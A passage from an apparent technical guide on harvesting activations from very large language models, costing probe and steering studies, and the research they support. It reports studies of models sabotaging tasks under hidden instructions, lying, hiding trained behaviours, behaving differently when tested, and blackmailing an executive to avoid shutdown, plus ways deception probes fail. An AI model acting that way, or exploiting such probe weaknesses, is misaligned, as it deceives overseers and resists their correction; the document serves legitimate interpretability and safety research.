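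Goodfire did not report how fast the same server runs without capture, so the overhead of its pipeline is unknown. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of DMI-Lib, a library that, like Goodfire's pipeline, stages activations on the GPU and copies them out in the background. Saving seven tensors per layer with DMI-Lib slowed the model by 0.4 to 6.8%, compared with 34 to 60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 54 to 71% for nnsight. Replacing the GPU staging with Python callbacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised decode overhead from 5% to 64%. The researchers were testing their own tool, on models of at most 14 billion parameters, but the result supports Goodfire's choice of design.

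### Throughput and cost

Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second with eight GPUs. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take one eight-GPU node about 60 hours, or 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire describes the harvest as an overnight run, which is possible with nodes running in parallel, since ten would finish in six hours. At the $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the compute costs about $2,400 regardless of the number of nodes.

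At 100 tokens per second, the same job would occupy a node for 347 days and cost about $333,000. Goodfire uses that speed to illustrate a naive set-up, but the comparison probably overstates the gain from the custom pipeline. Elsewhere, Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take ten nodes "closer to a week", which works out to about 500 tokens per second per node. At that speed, the custom pipeline would be about 28 times faster, rather than 140 times.

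Collecting activations from Llama 3.1 405B would cost more. At the speed NVIDIA measured on eight H200s, processing 3 billion tokens would take 113 hours and cost about $4,500. Both figures are probably overestimates because NVIDIA's run also generated text.

Speed matters less for probes. Ten thousand transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, take 12 minutes to process at Goodfire's speed. At 500 tokens per second they take 5.6 hours and cost about $220. A group could reasonably accept the slow method for one such dataset, but not if it expects to repeat the collection for every new prompt format.

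### Ready-made tools

Few research groups will want to modify an inference server themselves, and since 2026 they have seldom needed to. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes *vLLM-lens*, a plugin for vLLM that Alan Cooney developed. The researcher lists the layers to capture in the request, and the plugin attaches hooks inside vLLM's worker processes (usually one per GPU). On every pass, it uses vLLM's own records to find the row where each request's tokens start and which request they belong to, then splits the batch by request. *PreFT* relies on the same row markers and reports that they stay correct with and without chunked prefill.

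vLLM-Lens captures the residual stream on only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group, because the others hold identical copies after the merge. It moves the vectors to CPU memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the model's reply. It also discards surplus vectors, since vLLM often computes slightly past the end of a reply. Because it supports pipeline parallelism, it works on models that span several nodes, and its developers have used it to run lie-detection probes on GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Its main limitation is that it reaches only the residual stream, and a researcher who wants another part of the model has to edit its source code.

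The developers compared the speed of vLLM-Lens with that of three alternatives on a single GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older dense model from Meta, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as hooks in Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight running on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture.

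The developers ran these tests themselves on the Isambard computing cluster, where they had also tuned the plugin. One of the ratios is already out of date, because a development version of nnsight that they tested matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. Blum and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1 8B also put TransformerLens behind nnsight, but by a much smaller margin, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact multiples.

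The slower tools can do things that vLLM-Lens can't. With nnsight, a researcher writes an experiment as ordinary PyTorch code, which the tool turns into a graph of operations and inserts into the model's computation. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this covers anything a PyTorch hook can do, including work with gradients, and the same code can run on a shared remote service. TransformerLens reimplements each model with access points at every step. This is convenient for small, well-known models, but someone has to write a new implementation before it can support a new architecture such as Kimi K3's.

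vLLM has also included a way to save hidden states, its name for these residual-stream vectors, since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how it works. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by letting a small draft model propose tokens, and vLLM already had code to pass the large model's activations to the draft model. The new feature supplies a dummy draft model that runs no computation and stores the activations in its cache, and vLLM then writes that cache to disk. The file also contains the token IDs, which makes alignment easy to check.

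According to Schmitt-Ulms, this built-in feature supports tensor and data parallelism on a single node, which would be enough for the INT4 version of Kimi K2 Thinking but not for GLM-5 in BF16. The original design was meant to handle chunked prefill, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation now tells users to turn off chunked prefill. The documentation also describes an option to save activations for generated tokens, whereas the first release saved only those of the prompt.

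CUDA graphs are becoming less of an obstacle too. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin whose November version records the capture as part of the graph by default. In a test by Yu and colleagues at one request per second, the earlier version made users wait 10 to 15 times longer for the first token. Ko and colleagues report that the new version adds "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figure.

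| Tool | What it captures | Main limitation at this scale |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Other access points need changes to its code |
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Hidden states at chosen layers | Single node at first release; no chunked prefill |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Hidden states, attention queries and keys | No published measure of its overhead |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch tensor, and gradients | Slower than vLLM-Lens on several GPUs in a provisional test |
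| Hugging Face hooks | Inputs and outputs of any module | About 8 times slower than vLLM-Lens on one GPU |
| TransformerLens | Every step of the models it supports | About 45 times slower on one GPU; needs a new implementation for each architecture |

vLLM-Lens is the sensible place to start for most work on the residual stream of a very large model. Attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, are much harder to obtain. Fast servers never write these scores to main GPU memory, so hooks cannot read them. Blum and colleagues modified the attention code to keep only scores above a threshold, which slowed generation on Llama 3.1 8B by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the scores.

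### How much disk space activations take

The storage needed for a set of activations is tokens × layers × hidden width × bytes per number. In BF16, one token at one layer takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes on Kimi K2 and 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes on Llama 3.1 405B, compared with about four bytes for the token itself. Four-bit weights don't reduce these figures, because the model still computes its activations in 16 bits.

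The table applies the formula to harvests of different sizes. The monthly costs assume $20 per terabyte, which is close to what large cloud companies have charged for standard storage in recent years. Using a current quote would make the estimates more accurate.

| What the researcher saves | Kimi K2: size | Kimi K2: per month | Llama 405B: size | Llama 405B: per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of 10,000 transcripts, all layers | 8.7 GB | under $1 | 41 GB | under $1 |
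| 10 million tokens, one layer | 143 GB | $3 | 328 GB | $7 |
| 3 billion tokens, one layer | 43 TB | $860 | 98 TB | $1,970 |
| 3 billion tokens, all layers | 2.6 PB | $52,000 | 12.4 PB | $248,000 |

Goodfire's compressed files took about 33 TB, 23% less than the 43 TB in the table, which would cut the monthly storage cost to about $660. Storing activations from all 61 layers for a month would cost more than twenty times as much as the GPU time that produced them, and the gap is even wider for Llama 405B.

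The choice of which activations to save can multiply the storage needed. Saving DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full four-vector state at one layer for 3 billion tokens takes 172 TB, while saving the blended input takes 43 TB. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison from the developers of DMI-Lib, reports that saving Qwen3-4B's attention projections, feed-forward inputs and outputs, and other internal tensors produced about 13 times as much data per token as saving the hidden states alone.

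NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has no BF16 type. Converting activations to FP32 to save them in NumPy's file format doubles every figure in the table, and converting them to FP16 risks the overflow that Khatri found in Gemma-3-4B.

The data also has to reach the disk as fast as the model produces it. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer of Kimi K2 produces 200 MB per second, which a single solid-state drive can write. All 61 layers produce 12 GB per second, which needs an array of fast drives. If any step is too slow, the buffers fill and the model has to wait. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, capturing every available tensor during prefill overloaded the connection between GPU and CPU and made the run about seven to eight times as long. Capturing a small selection added 13 to 32% to the run time.

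### Storing less

The easiest way to reduce storage is to save fewer layers. A researcher who doesn't know which layer to use can first run a small pilot, saving the last token's activation at every layer for 10,000 transcripts. On Kimi K2 this takes 8.7 GB and is enough to compare probes across all 61 layers. The large harvest then needs only the best one or two layers.

Sampling tokens also saves storage. A random 1% of 3 billion tokens at all 61 layers takes 26 TB, less than storing every token at one layer. Neighbouring tokens in a text tend to have related activations, so a sample spread over many texts probably loses much less information than its size suggests. But sampling saves no GPU time, because the model must process the whole text to compute any one token's activations correctly. For a probe that classifies whole transcripts, the researcher can save only each transcript's average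 vector, although this may hide a signal that appears in only a few tokens.

Researchers can also train on the activations as they arrive, without writing them to disk. Schmitt-Ulms calls this online training, and vLLM's companion library for training draft models supports it. The training program usually keeps a large buffer of activations in CPU memory and samples from it at random to avoid training on long runs of tokens from the same text. A buffer of 10 million vectors from Kimi K2 takes 143 GB and holds about 12 minutes of output from Goodfire's pipeline.

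Online training makes sense for a single run, but the model and the training program need GPUs at the same time, and every further run with different settings means paying for the 480 GPU-hours again. At the prices assumed here, a second harvest costs about as much as storing the 33 TB of compressed activations for three and a half months. A team that plans to train several autoencoders over a few weeks should therefore store the activations, then delete them and keep the text. The text's 3 billion tokens take 12 GB, and anyone with the same model and server can regenerate the activations from them.

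### Checking the saved vectors

The errors described at the start of this section rarely raise a warning, and a probe trained on misaligned data may only look weak. A test on about a hundred texts before the full capture run will catch most of these errors. The test texts should include some longer than the server's chunk size, several that share a long opening, and many of different lengths within one batch.

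- **Token IDs.** Save each token's ID beside its vector and compare the sequence with the original text. This catches mixed-up texts, wrong chunk positions and tokens that prefix caching skipped.
- **Counts.** The number of vectors should equal the number of tokens times the number of layers. Eight times too many means that every GPU saved its own copy.
- **Agreement between GPUs.** Capture the same layer on two GPUs that share it. If the vectors differ, the hook ran before the merge and saved partial results.
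- **A reference run.** Process each text alone, with chunking and prefix caching turned off, and compare the vectors with those from the full batch. A gap of about 1%, like the one Khatri saw between batch sizes, is harmless. Misaligned or partial vectors will differ by far more.
- **Next-token scores.** Capture the last layer, apply the model's final normalization and output matrix, and compare the result with the scores the server produced. vLLM saves last-layer states without the final normalization, so the researcher has to apply it. If the scores match, the vectors are complete and in the right order.
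- **Stale data.** Send two different prompts of the same length, one after the other. Identical vectors mean that the hook is reading an old buffer.
- **Unchanged output.** With random sampling turned off, the model should generate the same text with capture on and off. Blum and colleagues confirmed this for their system. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left the output identical to the last bit, but that capturing attention queries and keys changed it slightly in BF16.

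The next-token check can't replace the reference run because it covers only the last layer, and probes and steering vectors usually work on middle layers. The reference run should use the same server as the harvest. Schmitt-Ulms warns that vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers can compute slightly different hidden states for the same text, and that such mismatches cause bugs in draft models. A probe trained on activations from Transformers and then run inside vLLM could have similar problems.

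## Training and testing probes

A probe is the easiest tool to build from saved activations. The researcher needs labelled transcripts, a layer and token position to read, a way to fit the weights, and a test on a different kind of data from the training set. Fitting the weights is easy, and most of the difficulty is in labelling the transcripts and testing the probe.

### Labels, layer and token

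In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built their lie-detection data from trivia questions. They first asked each question neutrally and kept it only if the model answered correctly, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't lie about it. The model then answered the same question under a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that encouraged honesty, and again under one that encouraged lying. The two answers share a topic, so a probe can't tell them apart by topic. The test set had about 5,000 samples from 128 system prompts. They used a separate set of 3,000 samples, with different questions and prompts, to choose the layer and other settings.

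The researcher must also decide which tokens to read. The last token of the reply is the simplest choice, and averaging over the whole reply is common. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI added a follow-up question instead. They appended "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes." and then "No." as the model's answer, and subtracted the second probe score from the first. If the model lied earlier, "Yes." is another lie and should score higher than "No.". If it was honest, "No." is the lie and should score higher. The subtraction cancels anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

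### The score

For an activation h of width d, a linear probe computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where w holds the learned weights and b is an offset. The probe flags the text when s is above zero.

The simplest way to find w is the difference of means. Suppose the toy model's activations average (1, 0, 2, 0.5) over honest replies and (1, 1, 2, 1.5) over lies. Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives w = (0, 1, 0, 1), the same weights as in the earlier example. The point halfway between the two averages scores 1.5 before the offset, so b = −1.5, which matches the earlier threshold. With this offset, the toy model's final vector scores 0.5.

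Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that minimise the average loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47 if the reply was a lie and 0.97 if it was honest, so minimising the loss pushes scores above zero for lies and below zero for honest replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines the standard probe as one that scores a whole reply by the mean of its token scores. If four tokens score 0, 0, 0 and 4, the reply scores 1.

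A high score on the training data means almost nothing. A linear probe on Kimi K2.5 has 7,169 parameters, so with only 1,200 training examples it can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Accuracy has to be measured on transcripts that were not used in training.

A probe's threshold needs to be set on separate data. Cooney and colleagues ran each probe on ordinary instruction-following replies and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. When they re-ran a well-known deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, they found that the released code calculated the 1% cutoff from the pooled scores of all tokens instead of each reply's average score. Correcting the code cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

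### What a probe costs to run

A probe's size depends on the model's hidden width, not its parameter count. Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes for six layers of Kimi K3 have 43,014 parameters in total. Their linear probes for Nemotron-3 Ultra have 49,158, because that NVIDIA model has a greater hidden width, though only a fifth as many parameters. An ordinary computer can train these linear probes, and even the largest probe design has only about 11 million parameters on Kimi K3.

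*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) assumes that collecting activations requires no extra compute, because the model is already running to answer users. This is true for a company serving the model, but an outside researcher has to pay to run it.

The developers of vLLM-Lens timed such a run by applying three lie-detection probes to 371 role-play samples, on nodes with four H100s each. The GPU-hours below are the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time, excluding loading time.

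| Model | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 1 min 58 s | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 1 min 56 s | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 3 min 22 s | 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 4 min 26 s | 1.18 |
| GLM-5, FP8 | 20 | 5 min 43 s | 1.91 |

The test on Kimi K2.5 took about 18 times as many GPU-hours as the one on Gemma, but at the H100 prices given earlier it still costs only $3 to $4. Loading the model takes more GPU time than the test, because reading 594 GB of weights at 1 GB per second takes about ten minutes, or 2.6 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs. The developers measured speed and not accuracy, so the timings don't show whether the probes worked.

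### Published accuracy above 400 billion parameters

Few published studies report probe accuracy for models this large, and the clearest results come from two from 2026. In one, Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On GLM-5.1, from the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 line, they heavily tuned the training data, probe design and settings. Their best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so a detector that caught 83% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies would score 0.91. They consider an accuracy of 0.91 too low to support confident claims about what a model believes.

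Hollinsworth and colleagues tested sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In SHADE-Arena, an agent has an ordinary task, such as paying back friends after a holiday, and a hidden instruction to do something harmful. BashArena is a similar test in a command-line environment. After every step, the researchers asked a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the two possible answers.

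The study compared a linear probe, averaged over six layers, with larger designs that read many tokens and layers together. One of these, the covariance probe, uses the average of the activations and how they vary together across tokens. The table gives the share of steps from the first act of sabotage onward that each probe flagged, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Model | Linear, SHADE-Arena | Covariance, SHADE-Arena | Covariance, BashArena |
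|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (550B) | 45.6% | 29.1% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 16.4% | 64.5% | 92% |

The Kimi K3 results come from the model's released four-bit weights, so a model trained for four-bit arithmetic can still support accurate probes. But the linear probe's 16.4% looks much worse than its AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still miss most sabotage when false alarms must be rare.

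The researchers set these thresholds on the test episodes, so a monitor would probably do somewhat worse in real use. Text-only monitoring was sometimes competitive with the probes. On Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol read only the agent's visible actions and flagged 65.1% of the same steps, slightly more than the best probe.

Other studies of deception and evaluation awareness used much smaller models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* both used Llama 3.3 70B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-27B.

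### Whether size helps

Probes generally work better on more capable models, although most of the gain seems to come well below 400 billion parameters. Across the 31 models Cooney and colleagues tested, all four of their detectors tended to be more accurate on prompted lies in models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A more capable model isn't always a larger one, since the index places Llama 3.3 70B below a 2-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2026.

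The covariance probe improved with model size up to 27 billion parameters and then levelled off in Hollinsworth and colleagues' results for a single model family, Qwen3.5. At a 1% false alarm rate on SHADE-Arena, it flagged 14.0% of sabotage steps at 2 billion parameters, 46.2% at 9 billion, 74.7% at 27 billion, 70.6% at 122 billion and 73.0% at 397 billion. Each model produced its own episodes, so the test may have become harder or easier as model size increased.

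This helps groups that can only afford a 27-billion-parameter model for development, but the best probe design changed between large models. The linear probe was the best of the four designs on Nemotron-3 Ultra and the worst on Kimi K3. Training settings carried over better. In seven of eight cases, the settings chosen on Qwen3.5-397B were the best or second-best on the two larger models.

No reliable rule exists for choosing which layer to probe. Kumar estimated the best depth at 50%, 18%, 65% and 42% of the way through Gemma models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, respectively, but the uncertainty ranges covered most of each network. A researcher moving to Kimi K2.5 should therefore run the all-layer pilot described earlier instead of copying a layer from a smaller model.

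### What probes detect by mistake

Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 AUROC on clean data at every model size. When he told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a poet, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model. He suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the surface cues that the probe had learned.

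After he added four of the styles to the training data, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.983 on the other four, and he concludes that narrow training caused the collapse. But the second experiment also read layer 34 instead of layer 27, where his figures show that a probe trained only on clean data already averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles at layer 34. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer, with varied training data adding about 0.06.

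A probe can also learn to detect the experimental condition. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes scored these as highly as the real lies, which suggests that they were detecting the instruction, not the lie. Removing the system prompt before capturing activations would keep the probe from reading the instruction directly, but the wording of the reply might still carry traces of it.

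Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on factual lies scored 0.460 on role-play deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A score as far below 0.5 as 0.147 means the probe ranked most pairs backwards.

Labels are hardest to assign for evaluation awareness, because a model may not recognise a benchmark question as a test and may take a real user's message for one. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of replies to one knowledge benchmark, 2.8% of replies to an instruction-following benchmark, and 14.8% of replies to real user messages. Labelling every benchmark question "evaluation" and every real message "deployment" would therefore give a probe the wrong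 labels for most of the second benchmark.

They then tested ten linear probes against the sign, and none consistently beat chance. The probes came from the original model, so the extra training may have shifted the activations enough to account for some of the failure.

Probes are worse at detecting lies a model was trained to tell than lies a prompt asks for. Cooney and colleagues trained seven models of 27 billion parameters each to hide a behaviour and deny it. The median balanced accuracy of a probe built on Goldowsky-Dill's method fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so part of the loss came from the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on far more data, tested them on the same seven models plus one of their own, and reported AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight.

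That is a real improvement, but the study included only denials for which a monitor reading the model's reasoning agreed with the label, which may have removed the harder cases. The probe also had no clear advantage over asking the model. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes." and "No." produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the best type of probe. Any probe study should therefore include this baseline, which requires no training.

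### A budget for one study

Suppose a group wants to train and test a lie probe on Kimi K2.5, using eight H200s at the assumed $40 per hour. It first asks the model 2,500 trivia questions and finds that the model knows the answers to 2,000. For each of those 2,000, it generates one honest reply and one lying reply. It also generates 2,500 transcripts of another kind of deception for the final test and 1,000 ordinary replies to set the threshold. With the 2,500 initial answers, that makes 10,000 replies.

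The calculations assume 1,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning, and a speed of 500 tokens per second for both generation and activation capture. NVIDIA measured a similar speed for Llama 405B, and a mixture-of-experts model would probably run faster.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 10,000 replies | 5.6 node-hours | $222 |
| Capturing activations from 7,500 transcripts | 4.2 node-hours | $167 |
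| Repeating both after a mistake | 9.7 node-hours | $389 |
| Downloading, loading and testing | 6 node-hours | $240 |
| Labels from a judge model | 11 million tokens at $5 per million | $56 |
| Checking 200 labels by hand | 6.7 hours at $50 | $333 |
| **Total** | | **about $1,400** |

The last token's activations at all 61 layers take 6.6 GB. With 1,000 ordinary replies, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 1.6%. If the probe is about 90% accurate, its measured accuracy on the 2,500 test transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. This margin holds only if the transcripts are independent. It will be much wider for a group that writes only ten lying prompts.

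Existing data can replace much of this work. Hollinsworth and colleagues released FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts whose labels mostly follow from the text or from well-known facts, so they apply to any competent model. Their probes kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 transcripts. If those transcripts average 1,000 tokens, processing them on Kimi K2.5 at 500 tokens per second would take 85 hours and cost $3,400. At Goodfire's speed, it would take about three hours and cost $120. Other models wrote nearly all of the text, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, so the group would still need to generate some of its own transcripts for the final test.

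A trial run of the whole study on Gemma 3 27B would cost about $60 in GPU time, based on the ratio in the vLLM-Lens timings. Labeling would cost the same as before, because the group would have to check the small model's replies separately.

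## Steering, and the controls it needs

Even when a probe detects a behaviour accurately, steering along the probe's direction may not change that behaviour. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study on the forum LessWrong, put Gemma 3 12B in a scenario where it faces shutdown and can blackmail an executive to survive. The model chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt. Its activations differed between runs where it went on to blackmail and runs where it did not, but steering along the direction of that difference with standard methods did not control the outcome. Steering along a nearby direction, between "desperate" and "calm", did raise or lower the rate of blackmail.

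### Building a vector

Researchers usually start with pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. To study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, they might pair prompts that describe a test with prompts that describe a real conversation. The steering vector is the same difference of means that gives the simplest probe, computed at one layer:

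v = mean(h for test prompts) − mean(h for real prompts)

While the model generates text, they replace each residual-stream vector h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards "this is a test" and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose the toy model's activations after layer 1 average (1, 1, 2, 0.5) on test prompts and (1, 0, 2, 0.5) on real ones. The difference, v, is (0, 1, 0, 0). With α = −0.5, steering changes the vector for "locked" from (1.5, 1, 1, −1) to (1.5, 0.5, 1, −1). The original vector has a length of about 2.3, so the change is 22% as long.

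This step takes very little compute because it needs only prefill. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a study of Qwen3.6-27B, used 270 pairs and read the activations at the last token of each prompt. At 200 tokens per prompt, those 540 prompts would total 108,000 tokens, which a node can process in under four minutes even at 500 tokens per second.

The researcher then has to choose a layer, the tokens to steer and a strength. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, used layer 40 and added the vector at every token. It tried several strengths and kept those that drew out the most confessions on a tuning set, which were 0.75 for a vector contrasting honest and deceptive prompts and 1.25 for one contrasting scripted and generic openings to the reply. It also computed a separate vector for each model, because the same prompts produced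 different activation differences in models with different weights. A group that moves from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3 should likewise rebuild its vectors.

Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the size of the push also depends on the length of v. A result is easier to reproduce if the push is reported as a fraction of the residual stream's length, like the 22% above.

Steering too strongly damages the model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tested steering at two layers and five strengths from −1.1 to 1.7. Steering in one direction increased misaligned behaviour and steering in the other reduced it, but at some layers stronger steering disrupted the text instead of reducing misalignment further. In a safety test, this damage can look like better behaviour, because a model that can no longer write coherently will also stop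 writing blackmail emails. Researchers therefore test the model's ability, usually in mathematics, at every setting they plan to report.

An ability test can miss side effects of steering. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that steers for bias, harmful generation or hallucination and also measures changes in other behaviours, such as sycophancy and commonsense morality.

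### The cost of one sweep

A probe can score existing text, but a steered model has to write new text because the researcher wants to measure its behaviour. The model produces this text one token at a time, a process called decode. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they act, and at normal sampling settings the same prompt leads to different actions on different runs, so the researcher needs many long replies at each steering setting.

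The number of generated tokens is vectors × strengths × samples × tokens per sample. One vector at six strengths, three in each direction, with 100 samples of 4,000 tokens at each strength, gives

1 × 6 × 100 × 4,000 = 2.4 million tokens.

Generating this text takes 80 minutes and costs $53 at the 500 tokens per second and $40 per node-hour assumed earlier. Reading the same amount of text in prefill, at Goodfire's speed on Kimi K2 Thinking, would take three minutes and cost about $2. A group that doesn't know which layer to steer and tries five would pay $267.

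Generated text costs about $22 per million tokens at these rates. A well-tuned server running a mixture-of-experts model with a large batch could be several times faster, which would lower every steering cost in this section proportionally. Slow steering code would raise these costs. In a test by Blum and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, nnsight increased the time per token by 154%, and the same slowdown here would raise the cost of the $53 sweep to $135.

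With 100 samples per setting, the sweep can detect only large effects. If a model blackmails in about half its runs, the measured rate has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of 14 points. Detecting a true difference of 10 points four times out of five takes about 400 samples per setting, which would raise the cost of the sweep to $213.

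Prefix caching can spoil a sweep without warning. If the researcher steers every token, including those in the prompt, the attention cache from an unsteered run holds the wrong values, and a server that reuses it will steer only the new tokens. Samples with the same vector and strength can share a cached prompt, but the cache has to be cleared whenever either one changes.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

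In the best-known safety use of steering, researchers try to stop a model from treating a test as a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises an evaluation, its good score is weak evidence of how it will act in real use. Researchers can steer its activations away from the concept "this is a test", then check whether its behaviour gets worse.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour was known. The researchers had trained the model on documents describing its own behaviour, which included using type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not during deployment. Adding a steering vector suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as if it were deployed. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered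 several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness without such training. The effect on safety behaviour was significant but varied between models.

Anthropic has used the method in its own pre-release tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SAE latents related to evaluation and with contrasting sentences such as "The following is a fiction/real scenario". Both made the model less likely to say it was being tested.

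Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results from the system card, the safety report released with the model. Steering against a vector that contrasted testing with conversation led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", and the model said less often that it was being tested. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects" on both measures, which is the main evidence that the testing vector worked because of its meaning.

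Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss much of its awareness. In a blackmail test, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to the passage Ivanov quotes, the oracle's answers suggested that the unsteered Opus 4.6 very often recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic also found unstated awareness in Opus 4.6 with a tool that turns activations into text descriptions.

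*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed several open models on similar scenarios and found that most almost never mentioned being tested. Steering can't lower a rate that is already near zero, so researchers would need an internal measure of evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues' probes did not reliably provide one.

How much evaluation awareness affects behaviour remains in dispute for closed models too. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internals linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema argues that the model's system card gives almost no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes its behaviour. Steering is one way to produce such an estimate, if its controls work.

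### The replication on GLM-5

Thomas Read and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5 and published the results on LessWrong in 2026. GLM-5 was a sensible choice because AISI had already seen signs that it behaves differently in tests.

The researchers used the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from its messages that an executive plans to shut it down. It also learns that the executive is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal. They counted how often the model blackmailed the executive and how often it said it was being evaluated.

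They steered all layers at once, following Anthropic's method. Each layer's addition stays in the residual stream, so a small strength can produce a large total push. If the vectors for 80 layers were identical, a strength of 0.1 at each layer would add up to eight times the vector by the end. To check that the steered model still worked, the team also ran it on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

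The experiment compared three kinds of vector. The targeted vectors came from contrasts between evaluation and deployment, including Anthropic's pairs. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing or safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". A third kind was meant to change the purpose the model attributed to the test, such as measuring safety or capability.

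The control vectors moved the blackmail rate about as much as the targeted ones. Steering with the book vector towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", the model didn't blackmail, and it often said that it was being evaluated.

The targeted vectors' effect on blackmail didn't always grow with steering strength. One vector made the model mention testing less often, but it also made blackmail rarer in the runs where the model didn't mention testing. If the vector had only removed the model's suspicion, blackmail should have become more common. The vectors about the purpose of the test looked at least as effective as those meant to hide the test, but the team called this result preliminary.

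The replication by Read and colleagues shows that a rise in blackmail after steering against evaluation awareness is, on its own, weak evidence that a model games evaluations, because a vector about bookshelves can cause a similar rise. The replication covers one scenario and one model, and it doesn't show that Anthropic's vector acted on Opus 4.6 through some unrelated route. Read and colleagues still think that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations.

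### Why an unrelated vector can change behaviour

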